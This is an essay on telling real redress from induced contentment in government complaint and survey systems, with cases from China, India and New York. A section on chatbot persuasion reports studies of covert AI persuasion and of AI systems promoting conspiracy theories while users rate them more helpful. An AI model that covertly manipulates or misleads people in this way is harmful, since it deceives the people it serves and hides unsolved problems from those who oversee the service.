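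Baik and Shen's appendix also casts doubt on the fall in actual support that Jiang and Yang measured. Baik and Shen found that the questions about happiness and the courts do not separate supporters from critics, and that before the purge the critics were, if anything, slightly happier. Those two questions produced the entire fall, so it may show that the purge worried people, including some who supported the government.

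### "Don't know" and other signs

Refusing to answer a survey question may be a sign of fear. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (Shen and Truex, 2020) takes the share of people who answer "don't know" or refuse on questions about the regime and subtracts the share who do so on harmless questions. *On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates* (Shamaileh, 2024) argues that the result is a poor guide to fear, because badly frightened people praise the government instead of saying "don't know".

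His model puts the answers on a scale from 1 (no confidence in the government) to 5 (a great deal), with "don't know" at 3. For a critic whose true answer is 1,

answer = (d × 5 + c × 1) ÷ (d + c)

where d is the punishment she expects for displeasing the government and c is how much she dislikes lying. She picks the option nearest to the result. If c is 0.2 and d is 0.02, the formula gives about 1.4 and she says 1. If d rises to 0.2, she says "don't know", and if it rises to 0.6, she reaches 4 and claims to have quite a lot of confidence. "Don't know" is therefore rare among critics who feel free to speak and also among those who are very frightened. In one simulated dictatorship about 42 per cent of people were critics and none of them said so, yet it had the same self-censorship score as a mild democracy.

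In Uzbekistan, fewer than 3 per cent of survey respondents expressed a lack of confidence in the government, and fewer than 2 per cent gave no answer. It is hard to believe that almost everyone there was content. In Pakistan in 2001, many people gave no answer, but over half openly criticised the government. Shamaileh suggests looking at legal and political limits on speech rather than at how many people give no answer. His argument assumes that governments punish silence to some degree. Where they punish only open criticism, a rise in "don't know" answers would be better evidence of fear.

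Another test is to randomly assign people to an anonymous questionnaire or one that asks for their name. If 85 per cent of the named group and 70 per cent of the anonymous group say they are satisfied, asking for names probably made about 15 per cent of people hide their dissatisfaction. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because people may have nothing to hide or may not believe the anonymous form is anonymous.

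An observer can also look at what people do, especially when it takes money or effort. If residents say that their tap water is fine but buy bottled water, their spending is better evidence than their answers, though it is a poor guide in districts where people cannot afford bottled water. Private behaviour that takes little effort, such as searching online, can also help. Jiang and Yang found that after Chen's dismissal, Google searches for "Shanghai Gang", a term from the power-struggle story that China's media censored, reached as much as 30 per cent of the level for "corruption". Searches show interest in a story rather than belief in it, and people may search less once they know that officials are watching.

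### When the government's machine makes the call

Some governments use automated systems to survey people, as Beijing does when it calls complainants back. The system dials a number from the complaint file, so respondents are not anonymous. Some people may find it easier to criticise a clerk to a machine than to a person, while others may worry more about a recording that software can search years later. Nobody can tell in advance which effect will be larger.

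Shamaileh notes that in many countries a large share of respondents already seem to believe that the government is behind the survey, so telling them this may change their answers little. That could explain the Chinese experiments cited in *In Search of Self-Censorship*, where people did not give more politically correct answers when told that a survey was affiliated with the Communist Party. They may also not have been afraid.

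A list experiment protects people much less when the government running it can check the harmless statements against its own records. Suppose those statements concern owning a car, having children at school, holding a library card and having moved house last year. If the records show that two of them are true of a caller who says she agrees with three statements on the full list, officials can tell that she agreed with the sensitive one. An outside body should therefore run the lists, use statements that cannot be checked against any database, and give the government only the averages.

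An automated call also needs its own placebo lists. The gaps in Russia grew after interviewers moved from paper to tablets, though Frye and colleagues do not know whether the tablets contributed. They also mention a similar experiment with online samples in which the lists overstated support for Putin. An agency that replaces human callers with a machine could therefore measure a rise or fall in hidden dissatisfaction when nobody's opinion had changed.

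All these methods measure a difference between what people think and what they say, so they find nothing if officials have changed what people think. Suppose the council persuades a resident that every old street floods and that hers is no worse than most. When she counts the statements on a list that are true for her, she now leaves out "The council left my problem unsolved", and she would give the same answer on an anonymous form. The list and the direct question agree, just as they would if engineers had cleared her drain.

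## People who are sincerely calmer although nothing was fixed

The resident who now thinks that every old street floods is sincere when she tells the interviewer she is content, and she has stopped ringing the council because she no longer sees a reason to. If no engineer has checked the drain, an observer has little to go on except her contentment. To decide how much weight to give it, the observer needs to know how easily an office can make residents content without fixing anything.

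### A say in a decision already made

Researchers on procedural justice study how people judge the fairness of a process, apart from its result. They call the chance to put your case to the decision-maker "voice". Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, tested whether voice matters when it cannot change the decision. An experimenter set students a work target. Some students gave their views before the target was set, others only after they had been told the final target, and a third group had no say. Those who spoke beforehand thought the process fairest, but those who spoke too late still thought it fairer than those who never spoke. A feeling of control over the decision explained only part of the effect of voice.

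A laboratory target matters much less to people than a pension, but people in court react similarly. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) cites a study of litigants in American federal courts who could accept an arbitrator's award or insist on a trial. Their choice was more closely associated with how fair they thought the process was (standardised coefficient 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20).

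People in authority have noticed this. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun how to make meetings between clients and the company's adjusters more formal, so that fewer clients would contest their claims. One of MacCoun's collaborators watched lawyers agree on a settlement that the plaintiff seemed likely to refuse because she wanted a hearing first. So the judge staged one in a courtroom with no audience, wearing his robe and seating her in the witness chair. She told her story and then accepted the settlement.

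Voice can also raise false hopes. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, found that having a say makes people think they will get what they want. A resident who has just had a good hearing may be pleased partly because she expects the council to clear her drain. A survey that week would count her as satisfied, but it might not if it were taken after the next heavy rain, with the drain still blocked.

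### An apology against five euros

Abeler, Calaki and colleagues (2009), in *The Power of Apology*, worked with a firm that made more than 10,000 sales a month on the German eBay site. Buyers could rate a sale as positive, neutral or negative, and could later agree to withdraw the rating. Between November 2007 and April 2008, 632 buyers gave the firm a neutral or negative rating. The researchers randomly sent each of these buyers one of three emails asking them to withdraw it. In one, the firm apologised and gave a reason for the bad service, without admitting fault. In the others, it offered €2.50 or €5. The average purchase cost €23.20.

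Of the buyers who received the apology, 44.8 per cent withdrew their rating, compared with 19.3 per cent of those offered €2.50 and 22.9 per cent of those offered €5. Real compensation ought to work less well when the loss is larger, and buyers were less likely to withdraw their rating for money when the goods had cost more. The price of the goods made no clear difference to the apology's success, though only about 120 buyers received one.

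The experiment had no group that received a plain request with neither apology nor money, so nobody knows how many buyers would have agreed anyway. The offers of money may have annoyed some people, and withdrawing a rating doesn't prove that a buyer felt better. But each withdrawal clearly erased a warning to other buyers, and eBay later abolished the option.

Apologies can also lose their effect when repeated. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2018), in *Toward an understanding of the economics of apologies*, ran an experiment on 1.5 million Uber customers who had had a late ride. The most effective apology came with a coupon for a future trip, and apologising was sometimes worse than sending nothing, particularly when the company did it repeatedly. That makes sense if customers learn from experience. A regular passenger can tell whether the service has improved more easily than someone who buys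 one lamp on eBay can tell whether the seller has. An office that deals with each person once, as many pension offices do, is therefore better able to rely on apologies instead of improving than one that collects the rubbish every week.

### Persuasion by chatbot

An office that uses a chatbot can give every complainant a long, patient conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and champion debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, mainly because they produced more information faster.

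Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could also change people's political views covertly. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

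The three researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also reports no evidence of large effects outside studies. Complaint lines are an exception, because someone who rings about a drain starts a conversation on the very subject the office may want to change her mind about, and she may have no other way to get the drain cleared. However, she can see the water in her cellar, while few people have first-hand knowledge of an economic policy. The 21-point result therefore can't be applied to drain complaints, but the weak covert effect is little reassurance either.

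People may also resist a machine less than they would a clerk. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants were told they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it. Telling callers that they are talking to a machine, which looks like a safeguard, could therefore make them easier to calm.

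An office also can't rely on callers' ratings to expose a misleading chatbot. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI system that argued either for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially. Participants found the version that promoted the conspiracy more informative and collaborative, so an office that chose between chatbots by customer rating, or trained one on user approval, could end up with a misleading one.

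A caller may keep her opinion but lose the confidence to act on it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less sure of their political beliefs for up to 21 days. A resident who was certain the council was at fault, and now only suspects it, is presumably less likely to complain. Surveys should therefore ask people how sure they are as well as what they think.

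### Power that prevents the grievance

These influences each began on a known date, but others have lasted for generations. *Power* (Lukes 2021, first published in 1974) distinguishes three dimensions of power. In the first, one side wins an open dispute; in the second, it keeps the issue off the agenda; and in the third, it shapes what people want and believe so that they never form the grievance. Crenson's quiet steel town of Gary is one of the book's main examples.

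The third dimension of power is hard to prove, because a population taught to accept its lot looks just like one that likes it. Lukes proposed watching what people do when power over them relaxes or they get a chance to escape it. He discussed the Indian caste system, where some groups in the lowest castes adopted the customs of higher castes and others converted to religions that rejected caste. Their attempts to leave their rank suggest that they had not fully accepted it.

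John Gaventa, a student of Lukes, applied this idea to a coal valley on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. One company, the American Association, held most of the valley's land and coal, according to *Extending Gaventa*. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), Gaventa asked why such an unequal place was so quiet. He studied how the company had gained control and how residents had responded to earlier defeats, then looked for moments when the company's control weakened. If a sense of powerlessness had kept residents quiet, they should have begun to make demands at those moments, whereas if they had been content, little should have changed.

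People did go on to make demands. A later paper, *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* (Gaventa, 2018), describes two organisations that grew from small groups in communities that mining companies tightly controlled. They fought destructive mining and unequal taxes, and eventually worked across their states. Both began with activists researching who owned the land. This suggests that people had been quiet partly because they did not know, or had not discussed, how unequal ownership was.

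A later protest doesn't prove that people had a grievance all along, because the research also brought organisers, who were a new influence with aims of their own. The protest may express an old grievance that people can at last admit, or a new one that somebody has just taught them. What the observer watches also matters. About 80 per cent of voters in the valley's four counties chose Donald Trump in 2016, and Gaventa warns that anyone who looked only at presidential elections would have missed the local campaigns against the companies.

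### Williams's principle

The philosopher Bernard Williams explained why some acceptance carries no weight. Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, starts from the idea that a state must be able to justify its power to each person it claims authority over. Otherwise its rule is just one group of people terrorising another. He adds what he calls the critical theory principle, which holds that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power in question produced that acceptance. The argument has five steps:

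1. An institution has coercive power over people and claims to use it rightly.
2. Power by itself justifies nothing, so the institution must offer some other justification.
3. The people accept the justification, and the institution points to their acceptance as support for it.
4. The institution's own power produced the acceptance.
5. The acceptance is therefore one more effect of the power, and it adds no support.

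The second step is hard to reject, since anyone who did would have to say that successful bandits govern rightly. The conclusion is only that the acceptance isn't evidence for the justification, which may still be good. Suppose everyone in a town believes the council looks after the drains because the schools teach it. The belief may be true, but its popularity isn't evidence that the council does the work.

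Most of the difficulty lies in step four, as Williams acknowledged. He thought the principle was sound but found it hard to decide when coercive power has "produced" a belief in the relevant sense. If any causal contribution counts, the principle rules out too much, because compulsory schooling contributes to almost every political opinion, including opposition to the government. If only threats count, the principle doesn't cover influences such as the judge's robe and the clerk's sympathetic voice.

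One workable way to read the principle is to ask whether the institution would have produced the same acceptance if its justification had been bad. If it would, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the acceptance is no evidence that the justification is good. This gives an odd result when a council has cleared the drains and truthfully says so, but would have lied just as convincingly if it hadn't. The residents believe something true for good reasons, yet their belief gives an outsider no evidence that the drains were cleared. That seems right for an auditor but unfair as a verdict on the residents, so the principle is better as a rule about evidence than as a way of deciding who has been fooled.

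Many complaint offices persuade people without coercing them, so the principle, read strictly, doesn't apply to them. Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle is really an epistemic criterion, about which beliefs people can accept on reflection, and that this conflicts with Williams's aim of deriving political norms from political practice alone. If Aytac is right, this is a problem for Williams's theory of the state, but it makes the principle easier to apply to a soothing chatbot. Williams himself moved towards an epistemic test in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), where he asked whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it.

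### Testing the calm

Observers can turn these ideas into experiments. In a placebo test, they apply the calming message where nobody has repaired anything. Suppose a council makes sympathetic phone calls to people who have reported blocked drains. An auditor picks at random who gets a call, both among residents whose drains are still in the repair queue and among those whose drains are clear. Nobody waits longer because of the test. The shares who say they are satisfied might look like this:

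| | No call | Sympathetic call |
|---|---|---|
| Drain still blocked | 20% | 55% |
| Drain cleared | 70% | 80% |

The call raises satisfaction by 35 points where the drain is blocked but only 10 where it is clear, which makes satisfaction weaker evidence that a drain is clear. Without the call, a resident is 3.5 times as likely to be satisfied with a clear drain as with a blocked one (70 ÷ 20). If the chance that her drain is clear starts at 50 per cent, a satisfied answer raises it to 78 per cent. With the call, she is only about 1.45 times as likely to be satisfied with a clear drain, and the same answer raises the chance only to 59 per cent.

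A message can properly calm people before a repair if it contains a true promise. If the caller says that engineers will come on Tuesday, the auditor should ask again on Wednesday. An office can defeat the test by using a weaker script when it suspects an audit, so an outside body should choose who gets the calls and keep recordings. This matters more with a chatbot, which may have no fixed script and may talk differently to each person.

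A disclosure test tells people how the office calmed them and then asks them again how satisfied they are. The auditor writes to a random half of the residents who had the call, telling them whether an engineer found their drain blocked or clear and that the office makes the same call either way. The other half get a neutral letter of similar length. If satisfaction falls by 30 points among people with blocked drains and by 3 among people with clear ones, most of the calm in the first group depended on their not knowing. The disclosure letter has to go to people with clear drains too, because learning that the call was scripted may irritate anyone.

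Some evidence suggests that disclosure works. In the conspiracy experiments, later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading chatbot. MacCoun also cites laboratory work in which having a say mattered less to people who knew how others had fared. An office could therefore weaken the false comfort of a good hearing by telling each complainant how many similar complaints ended in a repair. But the auditor's letter is also meant to influence people, and an alarming one could make them angry without good reason, as easily as the call made them calm. Someone other than the auditor should check its wording.

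In a removal test, the office stops the calming contact in randomly chosen districts, and the observer watches whether dissatisfaction returns. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o, an AI model, remained after a month. If the effect of the council's calls faded at that rate, about 14 of the 35 points they added would be left, and satisfaction among people with blocked drains would fall from 55 to about 34 per cent. Among people with clear drains, it should settle near 70 per cent.

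A rebound can have other causes, such as a drain that has blocked again or residents who miss a friendly call, so the observer still needs some inspections. The absence of a rebound is weaker evidence than it looks, because a belief may last long after the persuasion stops, as the valley's quiet did between its conflicts.

The easiest method is to compare people who received the influence with people who never did. In the covert experiment, the people who used the ordinary chatbot were the comparison group. Once an office has put its whole district on a new system, no comparison group remains, so whoever approves the system should require the office to leave out a random few per cent of callers from the start. Where it's too late for that, newcomers are a rough substitute. If people who moved in last month are appalled by the flooding and long-standing residents aren't, the residents may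 have learned to accept it, though the newcomers may just be used to a better-drained town.

All four methods need an influence that somebody can identify and switch off or avoid, so they suit scripts, apologies and chatbots. They are of little use for detecting the power Lukes described, which has no start date and may have shaped the comparison group too. For that kind of power, an observer can do little except study history and wait to see what people do when control loosens.

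### Overruling contented people

An observer can reasonably single out some causes of an opinion, even though every opinion has causes. A resident can watch an engineer clear the drain only if someone clears it, whereas the sympathetic call sounds the same either way. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, draws a related distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which works by deceiving them. This distinction is harder to apply when every statement is true. A clerk who says that many old streets flood in winter has not lied, but has left out that this one floods because of a blockage. The placebo test would still detect this if the remark calms people with blocked drains as much as it calms everyone else.

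The political scientist James Scott raised a different doubt in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). He argued that subordinate people seldom believe the official story, and that they feign agreement in public while resisting in ways that researchers and elites don't see. He thought the real puzzle was why they so often overestimate their chances of changing things. His criticism included Gaventa's book, and Gaventa has largely conceded the point. *Beyond the Prepositions* (Gaventa 2020) mentions dozens of examples of organising and resistance in the valley that he had missed or that had emerged since.

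If Scott is right, much of what looks like sincere calm is concealment, and an observer should try list experiments and anonymous questionnaires before concluding that anyone has changed people's minds. Scott allowed exceptions, including settings where subordinates are isolated from each other, closely watched and unable to talk freely. Complainants who each deal with an office alone, by telephone, are far less isolated than prisoners, but they are easier to persuade than miners who meet every day.

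The idea of false consciousness, the Marxist term for a mistaken view of one's own situation that serves those in power, also raises moral doubts. MacCoun notes that many psychologists regard adjusting to what you cannot change as a sign of good mental health. An auditor who upsets people about problems that cannot be fixed does not help them. MacCoun also argues that researchers can examine whether people have a distorted view of events without imposing their own idea of justice. The disclosure test takes this approach. If residents who know the facts say they are still content, the auditor has no grounds for calling them deceived. The auditor should record that they are content and that the drain is blocked, and count the case as neither redress nor a grievance.

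The last objection is that fair treatment is worth having for its own sake. Tom Tyler, the psychologist most associated with this research, and his colleagues stress that fair procedures help people with conflicting interests cooperate when resources are scarce. There is good evidence from New Jersey that people want such procedures. In the 1980s the state tried to relieve its courts by sending smaller car-accident lawsuits to quick, informal arbitration hearings. But many people preferred a hearing to a private settlement, so the share of cases settled privately fell from 92 to 45 per cent. In surveys they rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning.

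MacCoun accepts all this but warns that authorities can use respectful treatment as an inexpensive way to distract people from unfair results. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) report in *An integrative framework* that people's satisfaction with a decision depends more on fair outcomes, while their opinion of the institution depends more on fair procedures. A survey should therefore ask "Is your drain working?" and "Did the office treat you properly?" separately, because a single overall score can look good when staff were polite but the drain is still blocked.

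The risk grows when officials make trust the goal. *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States* (Tyler, Goff and MacCoun, 2015) describes how discussion of American policing shifted from what is legal or effective against crime towards what builds public confidence. Good treatment by the police may well earn that confidence, but a confidence score alone does not measure whether they also catch burglars.

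The students who spoke too late knew that their views could not change the target, but they still thought the process fairer for having given them. This suggests that part of the value of a hearing is genuine, and an office that offers a hearing honestly can still provide it. The extra fairness felt by students who spoke beforehand may have rested partly on a belief that they could influence the result, and an office that encourages this belief after it has made up its mind is deceiving people. The woman in the witness chair may have valued the chance to speak so much that she would have accepted the settlement even if she had known it was already agreed. The judge could have found out by telling her, before she spoke, that the lawyers had agreed the settlement and that nothing she said would change the sum.

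## Letting the complainant decide whether a complaint is resolved

A resident whose drain is still blocked can say so, provided that somebody asks her before the office closes her case. Under complainant verification, the person who complained decides whether the problem has gone, and the official who handled it does not. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The complainant reports a problem, and the office gives the report a number and a deadline.
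2. An official acts on the report or decides not to.
3. The official proposes closing the case and records why.
4. Somebody asks the complainant whether the problem has gone.
5. If she says yes, the case closes. If she says no, it reopens, preferably under a more senior official.

Letting the complainant decide is meant to catch false closure, in which an official marks a case as finished although the problem remains. It works best where the complainant can see the result. She can check a street light from her window, but she can't tell whether the water company has removed the lead from her pipes, just as the villagers in Olken's study couldn't tell how much gravel was in their road. She also speaks only for herself, so if engineers keep water out of her cellar by diverting it into her neighbour's, she will truthfully say that her complaint is resolved.

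### Beijing's 12345 hotline

In 2017 a woman in Beijing repeatedly phoned the city's 12345 hotline about a blocked storm drain outside her building. For two weeks the urban management bureau and the local township each insisted the drain was the other's job. Workers cleared it only after her complaint spread on social media. Li, Zeng and Liu use her case in *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* (2026) to show how the hotline worked before 2019, when the city began a reform called *Jiesu Jiban*, or "swift response to public complaints".

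Under the new procedure, officials ask the complainant about the outcome twice. Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer, in *Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing's digital citizen request system*, followed one report through the software. A man rang at 10.02 one morning about rubbish dumped at a factory gate. By 10.11 the case had passed through the district to a town, which had acknowledged it. Town officials inspected the site the next day, and the local village cleared the rubbish. The town then telephoned the man and stored a recording, marking in the file name when he said he was satisfied and then very satisfied. After checking the recording, the city's hotline staff rang him and asked from a script whether the department had contacted him, whether it had solved the problem, and how satisfied he was.

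The answers produce a response rate, a resolution rate and a satisfaction rate for each of the city's 343 streets and towns. Every month the city's Communist Party secretary names the ten best and the ten worst. *Putting People First for a Better Life Together* (2022), an admiring report by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, explains that the results also count when the party appraises and appoints officials. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues heard of one street's party secretary who had to explain a low ranking in six interviews in a week.

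The Academy reported in December 2022 that the resolution rate had risen from 53 to 94 per cent and the satisfaction rate from 65 to 95. Li and colleagues put resolution at 97 per cent by the end of the same year, so the two sources probably used different periods or definitions. They also report that the average time to resolve a case fell from over 20 days to under 5. Wang (2024), in *Technology-enabled hotline raises citizens' sense of happiness*, quotes the head of the responsible city department as saying that the resolution rate rose from 53 to 97 per cent over six years. For 2024, the Beijing government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025) gives 24.2 million cases, with 96.7 per cent resolved and a satisfaction rate of 97 per cent.

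At the start, the satisfaction rate was 12 points higher than the resolution rate. If the same people answered both questions, at least 12 in every 100 were satisfied even though their problem hadn't been solved. By 2024 the gap was 0.3 points, which suggests that such cases had become rare, unless people had also become more willing to call a problem solved.

Li and colleagues have good evidence that the offices changed how they work. When a resident reported an illegal building in a narrow alley in June 2019, the software sent the case to three offices within minutes, and all three were held responsible for the result. At a meeting in 2021, a street director put an overdue case on the screen and told a bureau chief, in front of the district's leaders, that his missing inspection report was pulling down the street's rates. Officials also started looking for problems in advance. For example,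 one district's teams inspected air-conditioner drains in June so that the hotline would get fewer calls in July. Since 2021 the city has worked on a yearly list of common problems, such as broken street lamps, that a street can't solve alone.

The same study warns of quick fixes, in which officials do enough to close a file within the usual seven-day limit without fixing the cause. The researchers made "performative compliance" a category after it came up in their fieldwork, but they did not count how often it happened. They also report that in autumn 2022 the hotline filled with calls about lockdowns and access to medical care, which street offices had no power to settle. That is hard to reconcile with a 97 per cent resolution rate at the end of that year. The city may have left such calls out of the calculation, or there may have been too few of them, among millions of others, to affect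 the rate.

Both studies depended on the city's cooperation. Li and colleagues had insider access through their institution, which the paper doesn't name. Their 42 listed interviewees are officials and hotline staff, although the text also quotes a resident. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues also interviewed 42 people, all from the government side, in a project commissioned by the city department in charge of the hotline. This access let the researchers into meetings that outsiders never see, and both papers include things that the city would not advertise. But neither team checked a sample of closed cases on site. Beijing very probably repairs more, and faster, than it did in 2018, but the 97 per cent figure is based on what complainants told the city.

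### Rankings and robots

Streets can also rank low in a given month through bad luck. A township official told Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues that his office handles about 600 cases a month. Suppose every street in Beijing really resolves 97 per cent of its cases. By chance alone, a street with 600 cases would score between about 95.6 and 98.4 per cent in 19 months out of 20, and ten streets would still come last. Party secretaries complain that only a few decimal points separate them. Officials in that position can't do much about chance, but they can influence what complainants say when the hotline calls.

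In June 2025 the General Office of the State Council (2025), the office of China's cabinet, told local governments not to set unrealistic targets for their hotlines or chase rankings for their own sake. It also told them to compare like with like and reduce the burden on the lowest-level offices. The Chinese government's official English summary, *China to further standardize, enhance 12345 hotline services* (2025), omits the sentence about rankings. The guidance suggests that the central government saw ranking as a problem, but it doesn't show that any city has stopped ranking.

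Under another clause, hotlines are to pass evidence about people who "maliciously" disrupt their work to the police. Some callers do abuse hotline staff. But a woman who rings every day about the same drain can also look like a nuisance, and the clause doesn't specify who decides whether a caller is malicious.

The guidance encourages automated callbacks too. In 2024 Beijing began testing a robot that asks complainants about response, resolution and satisfaction, according to the Beijing government's *Super Intelligent* (2024). The hotline gets over 70,000 calls a day and has about 1,700 operators. On one day in February 2019, when it was much smaller, it took nearly 12,000 calls and staff made 2,160 follow-up calls. Automation makes it practical to ask everybody, which stops staff from choosing to ring the people most likely to be pleased, but complainants still aren't anonymous.

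### Scores for problems that nobody fixed

Satisfaction does track redress to some extent. Hu and colleagues sorted 861 petitions, published between 2022 and 2024 on the website of the district they studied, by what officials had done about them. Visitors to the website could score each case from 0 to 100:

| What officials did | Petitions | Petitions with a score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
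| Addressed the problem directly | 269 | 95 | 92.1 |
| Took some action, but the problem might remain | 325 | 166 | 62.3 |
| Only replied | 267 | 148 | 31.3 |

The order is what one would hope for, and the gap between top and bottom is large. But 62 is a high score for cases that officials may never have solved. An office could roughly double its score on cases that now get only a reply by visiting the site each time, even if it repaired nothing.

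The scores are a loose form of complainant verification, because any citizen could give one. They also cover fewer than half the petitions, and those are not a random sample. People scored 35 per cent of the cases that officials had addressed and 55 per cent of those that got only a reply, presumably because annoyed people are more likely to give a score. The scored cases average 58. If the unscored cases in each row had the same average as the scored ones, the average for all 861 would be 62.

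The mix of cases matters more. Officials directly addressed 86 per cent of the 116 requests for information, which needed only an answer, but just 169 of the other 745 petitions, or 23 per cent. An office could therefore raise its resolution rate by encouraging people to ring with easy questions. Beijing's hotline also takes such questions, so an observer should ask for its rate without them.

Officials also chose which petitions to publish. They had to put at least 30 per cent of each year's cases online but avoided sensitive ones, so disputes about relocation or unfinished housing hardly ever appeared. Because the hardest cases are missing, the true average is probably lower than either 58 or 62. In the same district, people took more petitions to higher authorities after the new petition app launched, even though the response rate had gone up. This is better evidence of how they felt about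 the replies than a score from a passing visitor.

### The arithmetic of silence

Most people don't answer surveys, and whoever runs one has to decide what their silence means. Suppose an office closes 1,000 cases and asks all 1,000 complainants whether the problem has gone. Only 400 answer, of whom 300 say "resolved" and 100 say "not resolved". The office can honestly calculate three different rates:

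- **75 per cent**, if it counts only those who answered (300 ÷ 400).
- **90 per cent**, if it treats silence as consent (900 ÷ 1,000).
- **30 per cent**, if it counts only confirmed solutions (300 ÷ 1,000).

The true rate could be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent, even if everyone who answered was right, because the office may have helped all of the 600 silent people or none of them. It is above 75 per cent if contented people don't bother to reply, as the scores in Hu and colleagues' district suggest, and below 75 per cent if silent people have given up on the office or are afraid of it.

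Treating silence as consent also rewards an office for asking badly. Suppose a quarter of those who answer always say "not resolved":

| People who answer, out of 1,000 | People who say "not resolved" | Reported rate if silence is consent |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 90% |
| 200 | 50 | 95% |
| 120 | 30 | 97% |

The office could move from the top row to the bottom one by phoning complainants only during working hours, without solving any more problems. Nobody can tell whether Beijing's 97 per cent rate is as good as it looks, because the city's announcements don't give the share of people who answered or explain how it counts the rest.

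A case that can close only when the complainant answers might stay open forever, because people move, change their phone numbers and lose interest. This gives offices a reason to treat silence as consent, but a better solution is a third label, "unconfirmed", which closes the file and keeps it out of the resolution rate.

The observer can then chase a small random sample of the silent people, which is more useful here than sending another few hundred automatic text messages. Suppose the observer picks 60 of the 600 and tries evening calls, letters and finally a visit until all of them answer. If 30 say "resolved", about 300 of the 600 probably would have, which makes 600 of the original 1,000. The estimate is 60 per cent, give or take about 7 points. If 12 of the 60 never answer, that leaves a gap of 12 points, still far smaller than the original 60.

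### Closing the case without the complainant

Letting complainants verify a resolution does nothing if officials can bypass the check. The central Indian state of Chhattisgarh opened a complaints helpline in June 2026. The Hitavada's *Sai inaugurates CM Helpline, 1076* (2026) reports that it connected nearly 8,000 officials in 42 departments. The chief minister promised that a case would automatically go to a higher authority if the complainant was dissatisfied, and that this would prevent officials from closing cases superficially.

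Four months later, the state's public works department sent notices to 13 of its engineers, from sub-divisional officers to superintending engineers, demanding an explanation within 15 days, according to the Hindi newspaper Nai Dunia (2026). The department had reviewed the complaints that its engineers closed in August and September and found closing notes that showed no solution. The state told the 13 that such notes had left citizens' problems unsolved and made the portal's figures misleading. The poor notes came from three of the helpline's four levels, so sending a case up to a more senior official did not guarantee that anyone would look at the road.

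Later in October, the department in charge of towns and cities found the same thing in its own cases. Nai Dunia's *छत्तीसगढ़ में शिकायतों का घाव हरा-भरा* (2026) describes how municipal officials had marked unsolved complaints as "special close". The department restricted this status to requests for something new and matters that belong to another department, and threatened disciplinary action for negligence.

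The helpline's deadlines may have contributed to this. A case that officials haven't solved in time automatically moves up to their superiors, but officials can prevent this by closing the case. The newspaper reports don't explain why these cases weren't escalated as promised. Perhaps nobody asked the complainants, or perhaps a special closure ended the case regardless of what they said.

The department has told engineers that a closing note must now give the findings of a site inspection, the action taken or planned, its date, and what they told the complainant. This will expose lazy closures. But the reviewers found the bad cases by reading notes, and that method could miss an engineer who writes "Inspected on 3 October, pothole filled, complainant informed" without visiting the site. Catching a false note requires calling the complainant or inspecting the road.

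Timestamps can help show whether officials closed a complaint without dealing with it. New Yorkers report illegally parked cars to the police through the city's 311 line, and campaigners have long accused officers of closing these reports within minutes without visiting. The city publishes the times at which it opens and closes each request. If a car is reported at 9.00 and the police close the case at 9.03, an observer has reason to doubt that officers visited, without having to ask anyone. One quick closure proves little, because a patrol may have been nearby, but hundreds from one police station would be strong evidence that officers were closing reports without visiting. Officers who know about the test can get around it by waiting an hour before closing the case.

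Speed can mislead in a similar way when an office reports it as an achievement. India's central complaints portal, CPGRAMS, publishes how long departments take to dispose of cases and collects citizens' feedback on the result. Disposal times fall whether departments solve problems sooner or refuse people sooner, so readers need to consider the feedback alongside the times.

Asking complainants whether a problem was fixed can put them at risk, because somebody must know who they are. *311*, Streetsblog New York City's collection of news stories about the hotline, includes an October 2026 item about another police officer held accountable for harassing residents. A person who has reported a police officer's car will hesitate to tell the police that they failed to move it. Beijing's hotline normally gives local officials the complainant's surname and telephone number. It withholds them when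 the complaint accuses those officials of wrongdoing, but Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues note that local officials can still find out who the complainant is.

### When the complainant is wrong

Complainants can also say "not resolved" when the office has done its job. Hu and colleagues interviewed Ms Fang, the petition officer who had told the construction worker to wait for his late wages. She had been in the job for about two months. The worker, Mr Liu, wanted his money five days sooner than the mediated agreement promised, and when she refused, he insulted her and reported her to the disciplinary commission. Her superiors called her in for a talk, and their leader kept using the case as a warning to the staff. After that, she decided to be "cold and neutral" with petitioners. Mr Liu was entitled to his wages, but a bad score from him would have blamed the wrong person.

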